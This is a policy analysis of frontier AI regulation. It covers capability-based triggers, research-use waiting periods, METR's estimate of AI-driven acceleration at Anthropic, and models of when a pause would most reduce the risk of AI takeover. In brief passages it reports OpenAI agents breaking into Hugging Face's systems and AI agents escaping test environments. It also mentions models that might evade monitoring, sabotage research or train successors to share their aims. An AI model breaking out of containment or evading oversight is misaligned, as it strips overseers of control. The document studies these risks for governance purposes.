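A trigger based on what a model can do would not become outdated in this way. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers can measure it early and precisely, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that they use it to set common limits.

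But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

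Kaplan prefers to combine several signs: the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new models. Independent evaluators would have access to the developer's internal work. These signs would track the danger much more closely than training compute does. But a test of a finished model comes too late to prevent its training, and a company that wants to avoid new duties has a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. Capability tests therefore need a simpler rule to determine who has to take them.

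Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models. A law could apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and computing. Such a law would cover Anthropic no matter how little compute each Claude model used, so Kaplan's disclosure would make no difference. Spending is a better measure than revenue because a well-funded laboratory with no product may have no revenue.

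A threshold based on training spending suits new capabilities, which big spenders usually reach first, but a small company that later reproduces a dangerous capability cheaply would stay below it. A sensible law would use spending to decide which companies must report and undergo regular tests. It would also require a capability test before anyone, regardless of spending, publishes the weights of a model that performs about as well as one already known to be dangerous.

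The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Because this schedule doesn't depend on a new training run, it would also cover improvements to an existing model.

### Powers prepared before they are needed

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the ability to regulate before they decide how strictly to regulate. They want governments to have the right to demand information, protected channels for whistleblowers, and staff who can test models before release. The burden on companies would be small, and taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

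Passing a law and hiring experts in advance shortens the delay at the stage where legislatures are slowest. If a government needs two years for those steps and two months to use the law and the experts, preparation reduces the delay from 26 months to two. If the danger never appears, the government has wasted some money on salaries. Preparation also partly answers Ball, since a government that can act quickly has less need to act early.

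But officials might not use a power they have. LawAI explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could reserve AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, which would amount to a partial licence. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic the government relied on milder powers in the same law. A power prepared in advance is more likely to work if the law also states which test result obliges officials to use it.

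### American licensing proposals

LawAI concludes that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly require a new law, and Congress has not passed one. The three state laws require developers to disclose information but not to get permission. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

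Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is weaker than a licence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. According to The Next Web, officials would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten by the company.

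A licence keeps a model unreleased until the developer has satisfied the regulator, whereas the draft bill lets the developer release it unless the government wins in court. Requiring a court ruling protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which Amodei names in his essay as a danger of any power to block models. This approach might work acceptably for a hosted model, because a court order that comes a month late still prevents most of the harm. For open weights, the government would have to learn of the planned release, test the model and persuade a judge before the developer published the weights. The order would come too late unless the law also made developers give enough notice for all three steps.

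## Waiting periods for AI that builds AI

A law that stops a model's release may still let the developer use it internally. Much of that use is research, in which models write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next model. Researchers call this AI research and development (R&D) automation. It could make the danger compound, because a better model speeds up the work of building an even better one.

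In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive describes a wide range of ways AI can help build AI (Amodei, 2026). For years, AI models have done mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the extreme, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

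### When the loop speeds up by itself

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. When AI helps with AI research, progress therefore accelerates by itself only if each gain in research output more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next gain.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its software quality, meaning how much capability its algorithms get out of a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality doubles how much research the AI does in a month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

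Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, formalised this condition in 2025. It depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With fully automated research and a fixed number of chips, the percentage growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). As A rises, this rate increases if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, giving exponential growth, and falls if r is below 1. In the example, r is about 1.7 when each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and about 0.6 when it takes three times as much.

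In theory, the accelerating series takes less than 48 months in total, however many doublings it contains. Something would run out long before that, most likely computing power for experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not give an AI more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling labour alone multiplies research output by only 1.41. With that formula, the second doubling in the accelerating example takes nearly 13 months instead of 9, and the loop no longer speeds up unless the company also gets more chips.

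*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Software alone can't start a runaway feedback loop in the model, because extra AI researchers add nothing without extra chips. The paper acknowledges that treating compute as the only input is contestable.

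### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop is already running comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had a team equal to two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

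The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

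METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. This counts against the strictest version of the compute argument, in which progress can't speed up unless compute does. However, Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

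Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that one doubling of the pace implies a very large speedup in researchers' work. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Under the formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' work must then have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. One doubling does not, however, prove that the pace will keep rising.

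Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more each month to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra therefore estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that research work is now about ten times faster, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The staff reports may be unreliable because people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's estimate depends on the assumed formula. If the reasoning is right, a doubled pace that lasts is a sign that the feedback loop is getting stronger. Cotra writes that, on a simple extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

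Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts, which Anthropic said could accelerate other AI developers. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, the most important finding for the feedback loop, are also missing. METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

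The published results are also limited because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, and because good results on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

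Outsiders are likely to notice any acceleration late. The scores of internal models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. But someone who looked only at released models could conclude that, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A government that relies on public models therefore starts with a longer intervention delay than the company does.

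### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI speeding up AI development. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause.

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

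METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

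If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to say so and another 20 to announce a limit on how it uses new models in research. At twice the old pace, those 138 days would have brought roughly nine months of progress. The delay may have done little harm by itself, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the threshold was meant to give early warning, and a dispute over whether the speedup factor was 1.97 or 2 used up part of that warning time.

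### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic does

Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait before they use a much more capable frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security staff may still use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen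 the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with them by then. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

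Unlike the compulsory wait before release that Qi analysed, a wait before research use need not delay any income. A company could sell a new model to customers while its own researchers still worked with the old one. The public would then see what the model can do before the model starts to speed up research. At present, the public may not see it until months afterwards.

The rule needs careful wording because training produces many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, and a developer could argue that none of them is the finished model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor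 could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. If it had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also store up better algorithms and then apply them all at once.

### How much time a wait gains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has simulated these measures with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the simulated delays to two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

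| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

A waiting period delays later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to every new model. Each wait slows research on the next model, so that model arrives, and starts its own wait, later. By the time AI can do most white-collar work, the developer has gone through more waits than when AI first automated research, so the white-collar milestone is delayed more.

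But the total delay is smaller than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working during each one with the best model they are allowed to use. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the new one. How much speed researchers lose depends on how fast AI help is improving. If research speed doubles every T days, a wait of D days reduces that speed to 2^(−D/T) of what it would have been.

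| Wait | Slowdown if research speed doubles every year | Slowdown if it doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 15% |
| 60 days | 11% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 65% |
| 9 months | 41% | 96% |

These are immediate effects, and the slowdowns in the last column would shrink over time because the wait also lengthens the doubling time. The calculation still shows that the same wait slows progress little when progress is gradual and a great deal when the loop is running fast. As the AI Futures Project observes, people who doubt that AI research will ever run away therefore have little reason to oppose the wait.

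Adopting a waiting period a few months late does little harm if research speed is still doubling only once a year, but each month without one matters much more once the speed doubles every two months. A developer could also stop using a model that was already helping its researchers. That would end the model's contribution immediately, but the developer would keep every improvement the model had already helped to find.

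The six-week training delay gains far less time than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept repeating the wait. In the project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It happens once, and research continues throughout, so the training run that starts in January can use algorithms improved by six more weeks of research. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The training delay is better judged by what Anthropic does with the time, such as the security repairs, than by how far it pushes back the next milestone.

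### How far to trust the estimates

All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could use minor upgrades immediately. Gould and Bostock's results are broadly similar, but they come from the same model as Lifland's, so they are not independent support.

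The model's starting point is uncertain too. Its original version used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to predict when AI would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. This measure is closer to the feedback loop, but developers' reports of speed-ups can be unreliable.

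A single assumption can also move the milestones by more than any of the proposed waits. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results are easy to measure. The second is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. If AI improves equally fast at both, the variant predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

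That is a difference of 20 months, compared with the 3.5 to 5 months that a 60- to 90-day wait is supposed to gain. The estimated gain probably varies less than the estimated date, since the same assumptions apply with and without the wait. But the gain and the date are connected, because if judgement improves slowly, so does AI help, and the older model that researchers must use during a wait is less of a handicap.

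### Stronger limits on AI research

Before Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the American government to slow frontier development. It recommends starting with the simplest, then moving to better but harder ones.

The simplest option is a complete stop, in which the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones. This would need almost no preparation, but the project regards it as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data in advance to use when the stop ended, and human researchers could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

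A less drastic rule would divide the computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the project wants companies to publish the safety work. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use. Auditors would still have to check how a company divides its chips. METR had planned to examine the split between capabilities and safety research at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment.

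Instead of fixed compute shares, the government could allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This waiting period is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's. Compared with the shares, it would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once AI became very capable, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to decide what counts as research assistance, and companies could use any exception for safety work to get around the rule.

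The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a cap, such as the project's example of 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the chance of a takeover would reach about 42% after 18 months. The project calls this cap enormously high. It derived the number from a hypothetical case in which assessors estimate a 75% risk from development at full speed and think the United States could reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

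A risk cap would let companies move fast when they could show it was safe, and would reward them for choosing safer methods. But the project has since turned against relying on such judgements for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors under commercial pressure might therefore approve it anyway. Waiting until a model looks dangerous may also leave too little time to stop. A fixed waiting period is cruder, but an auditor can verify it by checking the dates.

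### Whether the waits are long enough

The harshest criticism comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic, and the simulations support this, since Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half as long.

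In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for the 14-day wait. Even if the return stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. The nine-month lag therefore comes much closer to Amodei's stated aim than his own proposal does.

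The value of a few months' delay depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful engineering is enough, a few months of extra testing and security work could make a real difference. Lifland expects that many years of slower progress will be necessary, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

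Lifland still welcomes the 14-day trial because it lets a company practise. Anthropic will have to decide which models count, which research is exempt and how to keep its own staff from using a new model too early. Once it has solved these problems, it can quickly extend the wait from 14 days to 90. The trial may therefore do more good by shortening the intervention delay of a stronger rule than by slowing research directly.

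Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. The company's caution is understandable, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a rough calculation suggests that, for now, Anthropic could wait longer than 14 days without quickly losing its lead. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival that does not wait, and research speed doubles every year. A 90-day wait would slow Anthropic by 16%, and the rival would need about 13 months to catch up. If research speed instead doubled every 60 days, the rival would catch up in less than three months. A long wait is therefore practical for a company acting alone only while it does little to slow the company down.

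A law that covered every American developer would remove this problem within the United States, but it might not arrive in time. If it took as long to start after Amodei's essay as the European Union's AI Act did after the release of ChatGPT, it would start in mid-2028. That is about six months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work in ronbodkin's slower scenario, but a year after the AI Futures Project's median date.

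## When a one-year pause would do most good

Waiting periods only slow AI research. The best-known call for a full pause came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the letter did not call for an end to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

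More than 30,000 people signed the six-month pause letter, but the companies kept going. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened since, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in Congress.

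In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, deceive people much, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But today's models are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and his main example is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He still wants to slow development rather than halt it.

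Amodei's argument is strong for research on the models themselves, but other preparations do not need advanced models. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post in favour of an immediate worldwide pause, points out that good information security could take years to build. A pause in 2023 could have given companies a head start. But they could have done that work without a pause, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered American companies far from secure against foreign governments. A pause would therefore not have helped much unless someone had made companies use the time to improve their security.

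### Pausing now or saving the time

A pause can also add time at a stage when extra time is not very useful. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof describes a "critical window" in which models are advanced enough to make safety work productive but not yet seriously dangerous. A six-month pause before this window delays it by six months without lengthening it. The pause may even shorten the window, because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime and developers can advance unusually fast once the pause ends. This stored-up potential is known as an overhang. felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts until the window closes.

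The AI Futures Project likewise values extra time most in the later stages, partly because smarter AIs can then help with safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that it still matters how long AIs have to do the research.

The project's members are confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time of the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin in 2026. Some think that would clearly do good on balance, while others think it would make little difference.

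The case for starting early is partly political. A government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. An early pause also sets a precedent and teaches officials how to run one. It might reduce the American lead over China, but it could also protect that lead if companies improved their security before they built stronger models that others could steal.

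Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) addresses the related question of when AI safety work achieves most. It estimates that work to prevent an AI takeover is probably most valuable if AI fully automates AI research within two to ten years. Each person can make more difference early on, when few people are working on the problem, but later there are more researchers, money and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If the number of safety researchers grew at that rate, a pause three years from now would give the extra time to 33–95% more researchers than a pause today. This favours a later pause, but it is not a reason to delay safety research, since early researchers train the later ones.

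### A short pause at the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours an even later pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he recommends in many cases moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before putting it into full use. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Waiting harms them because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

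In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. Few people would accept that gamble, and his later calculations account for aversion to risk and for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer.

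The best length for a pause depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, he assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easy discoveries have been made. The best pause therefore often lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, it is worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

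This pattern is plausible but assumed. Counting future generations could also justify a much longer wait, since a catastrophe would deprive them of everything. Bostrom leaves that question for later work.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary pause may become permanent. In a version of his model with safety tests, the best policy has no fixed end date. Developers launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they do not.

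### What a month's pause is worth

The economist Li Gan works out the trade-off in more detail in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models the period from the Automated Coder, at month 0, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

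The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which means a total hazard of 1.386. Part of this comes from having a dangerous model in use and grows with time, while the rest comes from building a stronger model and grows with the capability gained. During a pause, the hazard from use continues but the hazard from building stops.

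Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later hazard by the same proportion. Let m be the knowledge gained in a month, A the total hazard still ahead and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. A month's pause then reduces the total hazard by about

mA − w.

At month 0, m is 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The value of a one-month pause is therefore 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. A twelve-month pause is worth only about seven and a half times as much, because each month leaves less hazard for the next to remove. It lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is an assumption, because Gan chose m to produce it.

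The formula is more informative about timing. Gan's equations give these values for a month's pause at later dates:

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

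The value of a one-year pause falls by only a quarter in the first year of delay, then drops to zero over the next four months and turns negative at month 15.9. AI capability grows so fast that it covers the upper half of the range in the last three months, when three-quarters of the hazard occurs. By month 16, keeping the current model in use for another month adds more danger than a month of research removes.

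The turning point depends on what developers do with the computing power they no longer need for more capable models. If they move it to safety research, they learn 2.16 times as fast and a pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. A late pause would also do more good if developers withdrew the dangerous model from service, because this would lower w.

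### How much a late start loses

Gan's most effective pause of this kind starts at month 0, lasts 12 months and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Applying the same formula to later start dates shows how much of this benefit is lost if the pause is delayed.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15 |
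| Month 6 | 19 |
| Month 12 | 31 |
| Month 15 | 50 |
| Month 16 | 63 |
| Month 17 | 81 |
| No pause | 75 |

The danger compounds with delay. The first six months add about 4 percentage points of risk, the next six add 12, and the three after that add 19. A government that took six months to recognise the Automated Coder and another six to act would roughly double the remaining risk, from 15% to 31%. A pause that started in month 17 would do more harm than good.

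These figures assume that developers resume at the old pace after the pause. But computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year developers would have four times as much and could go faster. This speed-up, which felipecalerof fears, makes an early pause safer in Gan's model because developers spend less time with each dangerous model. Even if researchers learned nothing, a one-year pause starting at month 0 would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, and such a pause would raise the risk only if it started after month 12.8.

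The disagreement comes from Gan's assumption that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how much its capability increases, not how quickly. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same gain in small steps, catching up after a pause could add risk. Amodei's concern that AI could improve faster than people can understand it suggests that speed matters, so the 4.7 points are a weak argument for pausing.

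### When waiting is better

Safety researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weaker ones may stop being useful. Both are reasons to wait, but Gan finds that neither alone makes waiting much better. The table assumes a 12-month pause with the freed computing power used for safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Gain from waiting (percentage points) |
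|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 0 |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 0 |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 3.1 |

When both conditions hold, the chance of catastrophe is 27% if the pause starts at month 9.2, 30% if it starts at month 0, and about 32% if it starts at month 13.5. So even in the case that most favours waiting, starting four months too late adds more risk (nearly 5 points) than starting nine months too early (3 points). A government unsure of the best date should therefore start early.

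Slower progress increases the benefit of waiting to pause. Gan repeated the calculation with 36 months between the two milestones instead of 18. With both conditions in place, the best time to start the pause moved to month 26.1, and pausing then lowered the chance of catastrophe by 6.2 percentage points more than pausing immediately. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, it was still best to pause immediately.

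Bostrom's late pause would do badly in Gan's main scenario. Just before the end, the hazard of standing still is about 0.6 a month, which would mean a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed constant. Bostrom assumes that developers can safely confine a finished, very capable system while researchers study it, before anyone puts it into full use. Relying on this would be risky, since AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

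### Judgements behind the numbers

The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example", and neither the 75% nor the 15% is a forecast. Its 40% came from a different policy, the cap on each company's risk. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a 12-month pause at month 0, with no growth in computing power during the pause, and calls this a modelling assumption.

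Gan made other choices without data, such as dividing the hazard equally between using models and building stronger ones. The assumed growth in computing power is better supported, since it roughly matches the past growth in training compute.

The most important number is m, which is how much safety research lowers the hazard, and Gan writes that nobody has measured it. Researchers can count the faults they fix in a model, but they don't know how much each fix reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Amodei's claim that today's models are much more informative suggests that m has risen since 2023, but a government can't work out from it how large m is.

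Many people would put the overall risk well below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. A lower risk makes the pause less beneficial but does not change the best date, because it reduces A and w in the same proportion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, the best pause would lower it to about 1%, a reduction of 9 percentage points instead of 60.

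That may still justify the wait, even if only people alive today count. In Bostrom's model, they have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Combined with Gan's figures, this implies that a one-year pause at month 0 improves their chances of surviving to benefit from superintelligence whenever the full-speed risk is above about 3%. This rough calculation assumes that the benefits are worth as much a year later and that safety research is as productive as Gan supposes.

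If safety research is less productive, a late pause loses much more of its value than an early one. With the overall risk held at 75%, a short pause at month 0 is worthwhile even if researchers learn only 2% as fast as Gan assumes. For a pause at month 12 to be worthwhile, they would have to learn 17% as fast, and at month 15 more than half as fast. Doubts about safety research are therefore a reason to avoid pausing late, when pausing is itself dangerous.

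The formula also helps interpret Amodei's view of 2023. If researchers could have learned almost nothing from GPT-4, m was close to zero. But GPT-4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so w was close to zero too. A pause would then have done almost nothing for safety, and its main drawbacks would have been delayed benefits and perhaps less willingness to pause later.

### A limit on each month's risk

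A pause can lower the total risk and still leave some months extremely dangerous. Gan therefore asks whether a government could promise both to keep the hazard below a limit in every month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. The limit in the main scenario is 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

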